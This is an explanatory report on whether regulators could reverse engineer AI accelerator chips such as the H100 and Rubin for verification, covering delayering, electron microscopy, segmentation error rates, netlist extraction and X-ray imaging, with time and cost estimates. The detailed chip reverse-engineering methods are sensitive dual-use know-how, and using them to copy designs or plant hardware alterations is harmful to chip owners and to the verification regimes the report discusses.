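# Reverse engineering of commercial AI chips by outside regulators: feasibility, cost and limits of confidence

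## What a regulator would look for inside an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a modern AI system's work. Most accelerators in data centres descend from graphics chips, so people still call them GPUs (graphics processing units). A handful of companies design them, even fewer can manufacture them, and almost everyone else, including most governments, buys them finished. A buyer can measure a chip's speed, but finding out what circuits it contains is much harder because the vendor keeps the design files secret and the circuits are far too small to see with an ordinary microscope.

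Outside analysis means examining a chip without the vendor's design files, keys or staff. An export-control agency, a state that imports its chips, or treaty inspectors might want it done. How much they could learn is unsettled. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, think that even a state with extensive resources probably cannot prove a leading chip compliant without destroying it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, seem more optimistic. They point out that the semiconductor industry already takes chips apart to study failures and settle intellectual property disputes, though they class the same work as technically ambitious when the aim is strong security assurance. The two groups disagree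 less than they appear to, because the Oxford group is mainly worried about chips that somebody still wants to use, while the RAND group has in mind samples that the inspector can destroy.

### From the board to the transistor

Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, Rubin, is an example of a chip a regulator might examine. It reaches the customer on a board with many other components. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* describes a sample board with one general-purpose processor, two Rubin GPUs, 32 sites for system memory, and a lot of power circuitry around each GPU.

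Each GPU is a package, an assembly that holds several dies (pieces of silicon that carry circuits) and connects them to the board. Rubin has two large dies for computation. Wccftech reports eight sites around them for stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and NVIDIA says each stack is twelve dies high, so a full package also holds 96 memory dies. Wccftech puts the memory at another 2.5 trillion transistors. Discussions of chip inspection tend to leave out the memory, and an inspector would have to decide whether that is safe.

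Nvidia counts 336 billion transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, in its Rubin GPU, excluding the memory. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* gives the manufacturing process as N3P, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Engineers label each generation of chip manufacturing, or process node, by a length in nanometres (three for N3P), but the length no longer measures any one feature of the chip.

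The area of the dies is less certain. Nvidia describes them as "reticle limited", meaning about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, but gives no figure. A magazine article on Readly (2024) puts that limit at around 858 square millimetres, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* estimates each Rubin die at around 800. The figures for the older H100 are firmer. Nvidia's white paper gives 80 billion transistors on TSMC's 4N process, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* gives a single die of 814 square millimetres. If the estimate for Rubin is right, it has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly twice the density of the H100. That would give each transistor an average area of silicon roughly 70 nanometres on a side, including the gaps between transistors.

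The transistors lie at the bottom of the circuit. Above them are the metal layers, which are levels of wiring joined by vertical connections called vias. The number of layers depends on what one counts. Harack and colleagues speak of dozens in a leading chip, while Baker and colleagues quote "up to 100". Designers place many millions of copies of standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks of transistors such as logic gates, and software routes the wires between them. Much of the chip therefore repeats, which helps the inspector a good deal.

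A regulator would also look for firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip's own control processors. The factory often burns the first piece of it, the boot ROM, permanently into the silicon. The vendor can replace most of the rest after sale, so even a complete picture of the die doesn't fully show what the chip will do. Some circuits on the die may also be unused. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*, the H100's die has 144 main processing blocks, but the version for large servers runs with 132. The other twelve are unused for ordinary commercial reasons.

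### Five questions of rising difficulty

What an inspector has to do with all this depends on what the inspector wants to know, and the range is wide.

A regulator would look for evidence of which chip it has, meaning either the model or the individual unit. An image of the die helps a lot in identifying the model, but it identifies a design and not necessarily a product, since NVIDIA sells both the H100 and the H200 on the same Hopper design. A printed serial number is weak evidence of which unit it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates basic serial numbers as not robust against an adversary. It suggests using a secret key inside the chip or a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of random variations in manufacturing. Harack and colleagues note that the security of such keys is in doubt. They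 also mention sticking glitter on the chip and photographing the pattern, which is much cheaper.

A regulator might check whether a chip contains a particular known block, which is a group of circuits with one job, such as storing keys. The inspector knows what to look for, and perhaps where, and so can skip most of the die. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only a known security module to save time, but they warn that an inspector would also have to confirm that the module has working connections to the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

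An inspector can check whether a chip matches a reference they already trust. The reference can be another chip or a layout file, which is the designer's drawing of every shape on every layer, usually in GDSII format. The laboratory removes the sample's layers one at a time (delayering) and images each with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which moves an electron beam over the surface and builds a picture from the signal that comes back. Software then marks which parts of each picture are wire, via, transistor or background (segmentation) and compares the result with the reference. Nobody has to understand the circuit to do this, but the comparison produces false alarms, which are reported differences that turn out to be harmless, such as a speck of dust or a scratch from the polishing.

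Without a reference, the inspector has to turn the images into a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them, and then work out what the whole circuit does. The circuit may contain a hardware Trojan, a deliberate and concealed alteration, and the inspector does not know what it looks like. There are methods for proving mathematically that a circuit meets its specification, but an outsider would have to guess the specification, and Baker and colleagues describe such proofs as labour-intensive and difficult to apply to complex hardware even when the specification is available.

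A regulator would want to know whether every chip in a fleet is free of hidden functions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Delayering destroys the chip, so a clean result directly covers only the chip that was destroyed. Applying that result to other chips requires some reason to think they are the same, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. In their view, a state could test dozens of chips and still have no guarantee about the next one.

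### Who would ask

Export-control agencies mostly have the easier questions to answer. American rules define restricted chips by performance thresholds, under 3A090 and 4A090. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the rules depend on being able to check who uses a chip after sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either. An agency holding a seized accelerator with a doubtful label needs to know which model it is and how fast it really runs. Baker and colleagues think an inspector could check a claimed speed roughly by running the chip beside known ones, or precisely by counting the relevant circuits under a microscope and measuring the clock speed.

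An importing state may instead worry that the vendor, or the vendor's government, has built in a way to locate chips or shut them down. Chinese regulators raised this concern in 2025 when they questioned Nvidia about its H20. Looking for one specific function is manageable, but the suspicion tends to spread to everything else in the chip. The state does have the advantage of owning the chips, so it can destroy some to inspect them.

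The chips that treaty inspectors examine belong to the state under inspection, which wants them back in working order. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included on-site inspectors, seven included a registry of chip locations, and three included inspections of chip factories. Treaty inspectors might have to confirm that the monitoring circuit is present and unaltered in every chip in a building. They also have the least reason to trust anyone. In the situation Baker and colleagues consider, the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user may all be working together against the inspector on a government's orders.

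### Where an alteration could enter

An unwanted function can enter a chip through the vendor's own design, at the factory, or during handling after manufacture. A check that works well for one of these routes may be useless for another, so the choice of check depends on which route concerns the inspector.

In the first case, the inspector trusts the vendor but suspects the manufacturer of changing the circuit during production. The vendor's layout file is then an excellent reference, and the inspector has to check whether the chip matches it. The chips examined may also not represent the whole fleet, since a factory could alter only some production runs. According to Baker and colleagues, research on hardware security often makes a similar assumption, that the designer is trusted and the manufacturer or assembly company is not. This assumption suits a chip designer who uses a foreign factory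 much better than it suits an importing state, so the success rates reported in such research may not apply to the state's inspections.

If the suspect is the vendor, an inspector cannot clear a chip by comparing it with the layout file. Even if every layer matches, this shows only that the factory built what the vendor drew, including anything unwelcome. Baker and colleagues likewise say that, with an untrusted designer, one has to show both that the chip matches its claimed design and that the claimed design has no backdoor, meaning no hidden means of access. The inspector therefore has to work out what the whole circuit does or at least, where the suspicion is specific, whether it contains a particular block. A flaw in the design should appear in every chip of the same revision, so one sample can stand for many. But the vendor normally also has the authority to sign firmware updates, so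 it can change the chip's behaviour later without altering the silicon.

Handling covers everything after the die leaves the production line, including packaging, testing, mounting on a board, shipping and repair. Someone along the way could swap the chip, add a component or replace the firmware. An inspector would therefore first check whether the chip matches its label. Comparing the board and package with trusted ones also helps, because the die's layout file does not cover them. Someone can target a single unit on its way to a single customer, so an inspector who finds a hundred clean chips in the warehouse learns little about one that was intercepted. This makes tampering during handling the hardest kind to rule out across a fleet by sampling.

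### Presence and absence

According to Harack and colleagues, it is easier in all verification to prove that something exists than to prove that it does not. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Proving that something does not exist requires ruling out every place it might be, and the evidence tends to stay incomplete however much of it there is.

An inspector who finds a suspicious block can stop searching, check that region again on a second sample, and give the images to another laboratory to test. Mistakes elsewhere on the die do not affect the finding. For an inspector to conclude that there is nothing to find, every image of every layer must be good enough, the software must have traced the connections correctly, and someone must have understood what the circuits are for. Even one damaged patch leaves that conclusion open.

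A chip is easier to search fully than a country suspected of hiding a secret laboratory, because everything on a die lies within about 800 square millimetres. In principle, an inspector could examine all of it and settle whether anything is hidden there. Harack and colleagues describe a related technique for computing power. When the total is known and finite, each declared use that an inspector confirms leaves less computing power for undeclared uses. The same method should work for the area of a die. If the inspector can assign 99 per cent of the circuit to known functions, anything hidden must be in the remaining 1 per cent.

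The trouble is that a function can need very little room. Ansari describes a proposal by James Petrie for a small security block that checks whether a chip has a valid licence to run and keeps count of its remaining allowance. This block, meant as a tool for regulators, is a complete and useful mechanism, yet it takes fewer than 40,000 transistors. That is about one eight-millionth of the transistors in Rubin and, at the chip's average density, would fill a square some 14 micrometres wide. The unexplained 1 per cent in the example above would have space for more than 80,000 such blocks. Accounting for most of a chip is therefore good evidence that it contains no large undeclared processor, but almost no evidence that it contains no small undeclared switch. To report an absence honestly, an inspector would have to state the smallest circuit the examination could have detected, in which part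 of the die, and on which samples.

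## Taking a chip apart to recover its circuit

The smallest circuit an inspector could detect depends on how accurately a laboratory can recover gates and wires from the silicon. The most thorough published method destroys the chip by removing its layers one at a time, and produces a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of two decades of work in the field, finds that the literature generally describes the same sequence of steps.

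A NAND gate can serve as an example of that sequence. It has two inputs and one output, and the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. It usually consists of four transistors. Two are n-type, which conduct when their input is 1, and sit in series between the output and ground. The other two are p-type, which conduct when their input is 0, and sit side by side between the output and the power supply. At the average density estimated for Rubin, all four would fit in a square about 140 nanometres on a side. The inspector wants to describe the gate in one line of text, such as `NAND2 g1 (in1=w17, in2=w88, out=w203)`, which gives its type and the numbers of the three wires that connect it to the rest of the circuit.

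### Opening the package and removing the layers

Most packages are plastic, and laboratories usually dissolve them in acid. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2017) explains that a sealing layer on the front of the die protects the circuit from the acid. Some packages have a cover that comes off mechanically. An advanced package may hold several dies under one metal lid, which the laboratory has to mill away. Accelerators like Rubin hold several dies, and a slip at this stage can ruin one before anyone has imaged it.

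The laboratory then often destroys one specimen to make a cross-section. It cuts straight down through all the layers and examines the cut edge under an electron microscope, which shows the material and thickness of each layer. The laboratory uses these measurements to choose how to remove each layer from the next specimen. If it misjudges a layer's thickness, it is likely to stop removing that layer too early or too late.

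Delayering uses several techniques, often on the same chip. Wet etching dissolves material in a liquid, and polishing grinds it away, sometimes with chemical help. In ion milling, a beam of energetic ions knocks atoms off the surface. In *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node*, Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021) describe delayering a small communications circuit with 24 layers: 11 of metal, 10 of vias, two of polysilicon (the material that forms the transistors' control electrodes in older chips) and one of active silicon. They adapted a procedure for 130 nm chips and used different polishing and etching methods for different layers.

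The hard part is keeping the surface flat. The H100's die is about 28 millimetres across, so a layer 100 nanometres thick would have roughly the proportions of a sheet of office paper 28 metres wide. The laboratory has to remove that layer without digging into the one below. Polishing slightly too deep at one edge removes the wire that leads to the NAND gate's first input, and stopping too soon leaves residue over it. Either way the wire may be missing from the image, and the netlist will then show a gate with an input that connects to nothing. Laboratories judge when to stop by checking the surface with an SEM or an optical microscope, or by measuring the ultraviolet light it gives off under the ion beam.

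Because newer chips have more wiring above the transistors, some laboratories now start from the back, where there is only bare silicon to remove. The silicon isn't level either. Dizon-Paradis, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance*, mapped an Intel processor after thinning and found that the remaining silicon varied from 3 to 6.5 micrometres. They propose measuring the thickness with the SEM, since a higher voltage drives the electrons deeper. In their simulations, the signal came from about one micrometre down at 15 kilovolts and about four at 30. In a promising check, limited to one spot on a test chip, their method gave a thickness of about 2 micrometres, and a commercial instrument measured 2.2.

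In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) describe removing the layers of whole chips from the back. They first grind the silicon to less than 5 micrometres thick, at which point an SEM can show which regions hold n-type transistors and which hold p-type ones. Xenon difluoride gas then eats away the remaining silicon and stops at the insulation between the transistors, and an argon ion beam removes the layers beyond. The gas also destroys the transistors' active silicon, leaving only the insulation that surrounded it, so an inspector who wants to see the transistors themselves would have to prepare another specimen differently.

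### Imaging, stitching and stacking

For each exposed layer, the operator chooses a detector and microscope settings. Laboratories prefer to image wiring with electrons that bounce back out of the material, because these give good contrast between metal and insulation. They image the transistors' control electrodes with secondary electrons, which the beam knocks out of the surface and which reveal its fine relief. The best settings differ between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip.

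Slower scans give cleaner images, but the extra time adds up over a whole die. Wilson, Asadizanjani and colleagues (2020), in *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation*, imaged a smart-card chip at 4,096 by 4,096 pixels and spent 10 microseconds on each pixel, or nearly three minutes per image. They developed their software partly so that laboratories could use faster, noisier images. Poor preparation also degrades images. Residue from delayering can make the surface collect electric charge under the beam, and dust can hide a connection completely.

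A microscope cannot image a whole layer at once, so it scans the layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical size of an SEM image as 10,000 by 10,000 pixels or more. At one nanometre per pixel, a 10,000-pixel square covers 10 micrometres on a side, so a single layer of the H100 would need about eight million tiles, before allowing for overlap. At this scale, the NAND gate would be about 140 pixels wide and 140 pixels tall.

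Software lines up neighbouring tiles by matching the strips where they overlap, then adjusts the whole mosaic so that small errors do not build up. The repetition that helps an inspector recognise standard cells makes this matching less reliable. In a region of identical cells or parallel wires, tiles misaligned by one repeat can match almost as well as correctly aligned ones. If this happens across the NAND gate's output wire, the software joins that wire to the wrong one in the next tile.

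The software also has to stack the finished mosaics so that each via lands on the right wires above and below. It picks anchor points that appear on both layers and warps one image to fit the other. An offset as wide as the gap between two wires can move a via onto the wrong wire. Both images may be sharp, so someone inspecting either one alone would not see the error.

### From images to gates

Engineers used to segment images by hand on printouts, but chips now have too many transistors for that to be practical. Simple programs sort pixels by brightness, and newer ones use neural networks. Wilson and colleagues found the polysilicon layer hardest to segment on their smart-card chip, because noise made separate shapes run together, but they found metal easy. Gehrmann and colleagues, who worked with a wider range of chips, disagree about the metal. They say that the lines on modern chips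 are so close together that slight distortion can make two of them appear to touch, even though bright lines on a dark background look easy to segment.

An inspector needs the connections to be right. Suppose the software marks a few stray pixels as metal between the NAND gate's two input wires. Joining the inputs makes the gate an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the recovered netlist contains a working gate that isn't in the chip. The mistake would barely change a count of correct pixels, so some researchers instead count false joins, false breaks, missing wires and extra wires, as a percentage of the number of metal lines.

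A small difference in pixel accuracy can accompany a large difference in connection errors. Gehrmann and colleagues adapted Segment Anything Model 2, Meta's general image-segmentation model, to chip images. When they adapted one component, the model classified 94.8 per cent of pixels correctly but made 12.1 connection errors per hundred lines. When they adapted another, it classified 97.2 per cent correctly and made 0.8 errors per hundred lines.

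The finished program, SAMSEM, runs two versions of the model. One version shrinks the whole image, which can fuse fine wires together. The other works on small patches and sometimes marks metal where there is none. For each patch the program picks the more plausible result, and it flags the patch for a person if both look bad. The training also penalised wrong connections directly, and not only wrong pixels. Gehrmann and colleagues trained it on seven chips and tested it both on other images of those chips and on seven chips it had never processed:

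| | Chips used in training | Unseen chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAMSEM | 0.72% | 5.53% |
| Best earlier method they could reproduce | 4.44% | 22.25% |

After training on images of all 14 chips, the rate on held-out images was 0.62 connection errors per 100 metal lines.

This is a big improvement, but 0.62 per cent is still about one error in every 160 lines. Even if the H100 had only one metal line for every ten of its 80 billion transistors, which is almost certainly too few, that rate would produce about 50 million errors. This count also leaves out vias, which SAMSEM does not segment, and errors from stitching and stacking. Software can remove some errors by checking for impossible wire widths or spacings, but Karadağ and colleagues think fully automatic recognition will remain unrealistic and people will have to correct the output.

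These errors matter more when the inspector is looking for something small. A security block of 40,000 transistors, like the one Ansari describes, would still be clearly visible in the images even with dozens of faulty connections, though harder to understand. But a change to one gate or wire would look just like a segmentation error in the netlist, and the inspector would have millions of those. An inspector with a trusted layout file can check each difference against the images, but without that file there may be nothing to show where to look.

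SAMSEM's error rate is nearly eight times higher on unseen chips because wires look different from one set of images to another. Manufacturers change shapes and materials between process nodes, and layers of the same chip differ too. Specimen preparation affects brightness and texture, while the microscope and its settings affect contrast, noise and scale. A model trained on one chip learns some of these incidental features along with the wires, a problem researchers call domain shift. More varied training images would help, but few groups can collect them, and legal restrictions prevent many from sharing what they have. Gehrmann and colleagues released their model but could not release their images.

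Some researchers generate artificial SEM images from layout files, so they know the correct answer in advance. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) takes this approach but still describes accurate segmentation as a challenge, because image quality varies and the structures are complex. The artificial images also have to resemble real images of the target chip, which is hard to check before the laboratory has imaged the chip.

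I think domain shift would create more work for a regulator with one important target, but wouldn't stop it. Analysts already usually label some images from each layer by hand and train a model to handle the rest. An accelerator has dozens of layers and would supply more than enough images. But 5.53 per cent, like the other figures in the table, may not carry over to a 3 nm chip. The finest structures in the SAMSEM images were about 20 nm, and the seven unseen chips contributed only 66 labelled images in total.

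Once the software has marked the shapes, it can extract the netlist. In the method Fyrbiak and colleagues describe, a person identifies each kind of standard cell once by working out what its transistors do, and software then finds the other copies. For the NAND gate, the analyst sees two transistors in series and two side by side, checks which pair connects to ground, and adds the pattern to the library. The software matches the pattern at the gate's position, follows each of its three connections through vias and wires to other cells, and writes the gate's line in the netlist. Other programs skip the library, identify every transistor separately and look for groups wired like known gates.

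Working from a library saves a great deal of labour, but a single mistake in it can be repeated throughout the netlist. If the analyst confuses n-type with p-type transistors, and so power with ground, a NAND gate looks like a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Every NAND gate of that pattern then appears in the netlist as a NOR gate. This is one reason it helps to identify the transistor types before delayering goes further. An error repeated a million times should be easier to notice than one stray connection, because large parts of the recovered circuit would make no sense. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that some errors may take less work to correct in the netlist than in the images, for instance by looking for structural inconsistencies, though most methods for analysing a netlist assume that it has no errors.

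### Why one chip is not enough

The cross-section uses up one specimen, and delayering destroys each layer, so a laboratory cannot retake an image if it discovers the blur after moving on. Fyrbiak and colleagues mention that a single scratch from a speck of dust can end the work on a sample. The risk grows with the number of layers. If a laboratory had a 98 per cent chance of getting through each layer without serious damage, it would get through fifty layers only about 36 per cent of the time. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several specimens of the same chip.

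With several specimens, the laboratory can fill in a damaged patch on one using the same area of another. It can also compare two complete sets of images and have people check only the places where the images disagree. If errors fell at random on 0.62 per cent of lines in each set, about 38 lines in a million would be wrong in both. In practice the overlap would be larger, because thin wires with narrow gaps are difficult on every specimen.

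The inspector also has to assume that the specimens are identical, which is reasonable for learning the vendor's design but much less so for finding an alteration in one unit. If dust covers the altered patch and the laboratory fills it in from an unaltered chip, the recovered netlist will omit the alteration. A report based on several specimens would therefore need to record which chip each patch came from.

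### Which chips researchers have taken apart

Karadağ and colleagues provide the broadest review of public research. They found 571 papers through database searches and another 402 by following citations until a round added only one new paper. They narrowed these 973 papers to 344 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 187 after two authors reviewed each paper. Of the 187, 87 cover recovering circuits from manufactured chips, 23 cover FPGAs, which are chips that customers configure after purchase, and 77 cover netlist analysis.

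The chip papers mostly cover old technology. Karadağ and colleagues could plot the process node for 40 of them, and most of these fall between 180 and 28 nm, nodes that manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover FinFET chips, introduced around 2012, in which the current runs through a thin upright fin of silicon with the control electrode wrapped over it. No paper covers gate-all-around transistors, which arrived around 2022 and have the electrode on every side of the channel. The H100 and Rubin are both FinFET chips, so the lack of gate-all-around work matters more for their successors, but four papers are still very little evidence about FinFET chips.

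A further 39 papers do not state the chip's node. Some of them may cover newer chips than the papers that do, since researchers who work on commercial products often can't disclose which products they studied. Gehrmann and colleagues, for example, cite legal reasons for giving only a range of sizes for most of their chips. The 39 papers should not count as evidence either way.

The survey's selection rules also leave out some relevant work. Karadağ and colleagues excluded technical reports, papers that were not in English, and studies of particular hardware Trojans, so the survey is a poor guide to what a Chinese laboratory has published in Chinese or what a government laboratory has written up without peer review. Their conclusion that nobody can properly verify current nodes seems sound for the open, English-language literature, but it leaves open whether anyone can do it at all.

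### Physical limits or money

Fyrbiak and colleagues claim that reverse engineering always succeeds given enough resources, and that the only question is how long it takes and what it costs. They do not demonstrate this, and such a general claim is hard to test, but the results on newer chips tend to support it.

*Preparation, Imaging, and Design Extraction of the Front-End-of-Line and Middle-of-Line* (Udelhoven, Baur and colleagues, 2021) describes reconstructing the transistors and the lowest level of connections in a large region of a 14 nm FinFET chip. It reports a 100 per cent match with the original layout file, so FinFETs are evidently not a physical barrier in themselves. But the chip was custom, and the result covered only part of the die and excluded the upper wiring. The team also had the layout file to check against, which an outside analyst would lack. The paper calls the work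 a critical first step towards checking a whole chip.

The most advanced public work I can point to comes from organisations with state or industrial money behind them. Universities mostly lack the equipment for it, which costs millions of dollars. All eight people who wrote the 45 nm article also worked on the 14 nm paper, and Patel and colleagues list their employers as Battelle, an American research contractor, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. DiBattista and colleagues, who delayered whole 10 nm chips, work for Varioscale, which makes the equipment, and the defence company L3Harris. They note that features on such chips are often too small, and the layers too many, for optical microscopes or X-rays.

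Commercial laboratories were working on small nodes years ago. Pawlowicz (2016) gave a conference talk for the Canadian company TechInsights titled *Large Scale Integrated Circuit Schematic Reconstruction Below 14 nm*, though the title doesn't show how complete the reconstruction was. The company's catalogue is better evidence of what customers can routinely buy. It includes a report on a Samsung processor from an 8 nm-class FinFET process, with cross-sections and photographs of the die. Other reports include SEM views of the fins, control electrodes and finest wires, and a photograph that labels the die's main functional blocks. These reports show that the company can expose and image such structures, but they fall far short of a netlist of every gate.

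None of this proves that the method works at 3 nm. The finest wires on current chips are still roughly ten nanometres wide, and the best SEMs resolve details of about one nanometre, so I expect the wires to remain visible. Thinner layers and narrower gaps are more likely to cause trouble, because they make a small error in polishing or alignment more damaging. With the die as large as before, there are also more places for such an error to occur. A larger budget can pay for better instruments and more specimens, but it may not be enough to get a complete set of clean images from an 800-square-millimetre die. No published work has shown that anyone has obtained such a set from a leading accelerator.

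Secrecy makes it hard to tell how far ahead the better-funded laboratories are. Karadağ and colleagues found that 10 per cent of papers with defence funding or affiliations released tools or data, and 7 per cent of those with industry affiliations, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. Companies want to protect their methods, and copyright and confidentiality agreements restrict the sharing of chip images. Under European export rules, even open-source software for this work could count as a dual-use technology that needs a licence. A government agency can pay a contractor to take a chip apart, but, as Karadağ and colleagues point out, it cannot independently check the result when the contractor's tools and data are proprietary. The agency has to trust the contractor, and in a treaty dispute the other government would have even less reason to do so.

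## Imaging a chip without destroying it

Delayering destroys the chip, so two governments that dispute a result cannot send the same chip to a third laboratory. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image a leading chip. But in *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) think X-rays could in principle image billions of transistors and their wiring, and could yield meaningful information about a commercial chip's integrity within a few days. In experiments so far, X-rays have imaged a patch of circuit narrower than a hair but have not imaged a whole accelerator.

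### How X-rays produce a picture of a circuit

An SEM shows little below the surface, and microscopes that send electrons right through a specimen need slices no more than a few hundred nanometres thick. X-rays penetrate much further because they interact weakly with matter. *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*, from the Paul Scherrer Institut, explains that this weak interaction also makes it hard to build a strong X-ray lens. The institute runs the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron, in which electrons circulating in a ring give off very bright X-rays. Its researchers use ptychography, a technique that calculates the image instead of focusing it with a lens.

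The instrument confines the X-rays to a small spot on the sample. The beam is coherent, meaning its waves are in step, so waves that pass through different wires interfere and leave a diffraction pattern of bright and dark speckles on a detector some metres behind the sample. The stage then shifts the sample by less than the width of the spot, and the detector records another pattern. This repeats until overlapping spots cover the whole area being imaged.

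The detector measures how bright the X-rays are but not where each wave is in its cycle (its phase), and without the phase many different objects could explain a single pattern. The overlap between spots supplies the missing information. Software starts with a guess at the image, calculates the pattern each spot would have produced, corrects the guess wherever the calculated brightness differs from the recorded one, and repeats. Because each part of the circuit lies under several spots, its image has to match several patterns at once, and few images do. Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits*, ran 1,000 rounds for each view of a chip. The sharpness of the result depends on the widest angle at which the detector can catch scattered X-rays, how many X-rays it counts, and how precisely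 the stage positions the sample, but not on the size of the spot.

Each scan produces one projection, in which all the chip's layers overlap. To separate the layers, the instrument turns the sample slightly and scans it again, hundreds or thousands of times. Software then combines the projections into a 3D volume, much as a hospital CT scanner does. An inspector can view each metal layer as a slice of that volume and return to any slice later.

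### From a pillar to a flat chip

The Swiss group's 2017 paper, *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, reports a resolution of 14.6 nm. One of its specimens came from an Intel processor made in a 22 nm FinFET process. *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* (Robinson, 2017) describes the sample as about 10 micrometres across, with its narrowest visible lines about 45 nm wide.

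"Non-destructive" here describes only the X-ray measurement. The sample has to turn in the beam, so researchers first cut a small pillar out of the chip, a step the Paul Scherrer Institut itself calls destructive. The processor could not have worked afterwards. The scan is also slow. *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2019) reports that another pillar of the same width needed 914 projections at 90 seconds each, or about 23 hours.

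Laminography can image a whole chip because it tilts the axis of rotation. The chip turns in its own plane while the beam passes through at a slant, so the X-rays cross roughly the same thickness in every view. If the chip were rotated like a pillar, the beam would have to cross millimetres of silicon when the chip was edge-on. Kang and colleagues used an angle of 61 degrees between the beam and the axis.

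The drawback is that no view is close to edge-on, and edge-on views best show where one layer stops and the next begins. Each projection fills in one plane of the volume's Fourier transform, which describes the volume as a sum of regular waves with different spacings and directions. At 61 degrees, every plane misses the waves whose direction lies within 29 degrees of the vertical. Researchers call this gap the missing cone. The picture is therefore sharp along the layers and blurrier from top to bottom. Neighbouring wires on one level are clearly distinguishable, but a thin gap between a via and the wire it should touch is harder to see.

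The 2019 experiment used a general-purpose logic chip, 2.5 mm square, made in a 16 nm FinFET process. The team polished its silicon down to 20 micrometres so that enough X-rays could get through. They first scanned an area 300 by 300 micrometres at a resolution of 500 nm, which took 30 hours. Then, without touching the chip again, they chose a circle 40 micrometres across, about one five-thousandth of the chip's area, and scanned it at 18.9 nm in 60 hours. The reconstructed volume was about 8 micrometres deep and resolved the wiring down to the lowest layer.

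The images were good enough for Holler and colleagues to check part of a low metal layer against the layout file, and they found every connection correct. They also replaced a small piece of the layout file with a false pattern, and their software found the mismatch. This was a fair test of the comparison but an easy one, because the team altered a whole patch of wiring and knew where it was. They describe no electrical test of the chip after the scan, so the experiment shows that the chip stayed in one piece but not that it still worked.

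In 2024 the group reached a resolution of 4 nm. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) explains that they replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, so that software could measure and correct for a slight wobble in the beam. Data collection took 40 hours. The group had gone back to tomography, which meant cutting up the chip to image a pillar only a few micrometres wide. Laminography has not yet matched this resolution. Imaging a flat chip is also limited by depth of field, the thickness over which the image stays sharp, which shrinks with the square of the resolution. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that extends the depth of field at least tenfold.

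### The sum for a whole accelerator

The 19 nm scan gives a rate that one can apply to the H100, whose die measures 814 square millimetres:

- Area of one scan: π × 20² ≈ 1,257 square micrometres
- Scans needed: 814,000,000 ÷ 1,257 ≈ 648,000
- Time: 648,000 × 60 hours ≈ 39 million hours, or about 4,400 years

This leaves out any overlap between neighbouring scans. Rubin, with two dies of about that size, would take twice as long. Neither chip would fit in the instrument, which can reach an area of only 12 by 12 mm.

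Brighter X-rays would greatly shorten the imaging time. *SLS-2*, a description of the Swiss Light Source's upgrade, puts the gain in coherent X-rays at roughly 40-fold, which would cut 4,400 years to 110 if everything else kept pace. Holler and colleagues expect a hundredfold gain from a better source, tenfold from accepting a wider range of wavelengths and tenfold from better optics. Together, these gains would make imaging 10,000 times faster and cut the time for an H100 die to about five months.

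A five-month scan of one chip would be slow but affordable for a government, so it matters whether that division is legitimate. Holler and colleagues are less optimistic. They predict that, with all three improvements, one square millimetre would take just under 30 hours at 50 nm. At that rate, the H100 would take nearly three years, and the scan would still miss its finest wires. Stages and detectors have to speed up along with the source. Holler and colleagues also predict that the same 10,000-fold gain, if used to sharpen the image, would improve the resolution of a 60-hour scan from 19 nm to 2 nm. That implies that the X-rays needed grow with about the fourth power of the sharpness, so going from 19 nm to 4 nm would take some 500 times as many. By that crude rule, scanning an H100 sharply enough to see the finest wires would increase the estimate from five months to about two centuries.

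Taking fewer views would also save time. Kang and colleagues scanned an area of 26 by 38 micrometres from 2,000 angles in 11.1 hours, then tested how well a neural network could rebuild the volume from only 125 of them. They report a good match in a region about 4 micrometres wide, but they compared the result with their own full X-ray reconstruction and excluded layers that were ambiguous even there. With 125 views, an H100 die would take 64 years to scan instead of about 1,000, though with image elements 27 nm wide. The network fills the missing cone with whatever structure best fits the data and its built-in bias toward simple shapes. This is sensible for an ordinary circuit, but someone would have to test whether the method preserves an unusual alteration or smooths it away.

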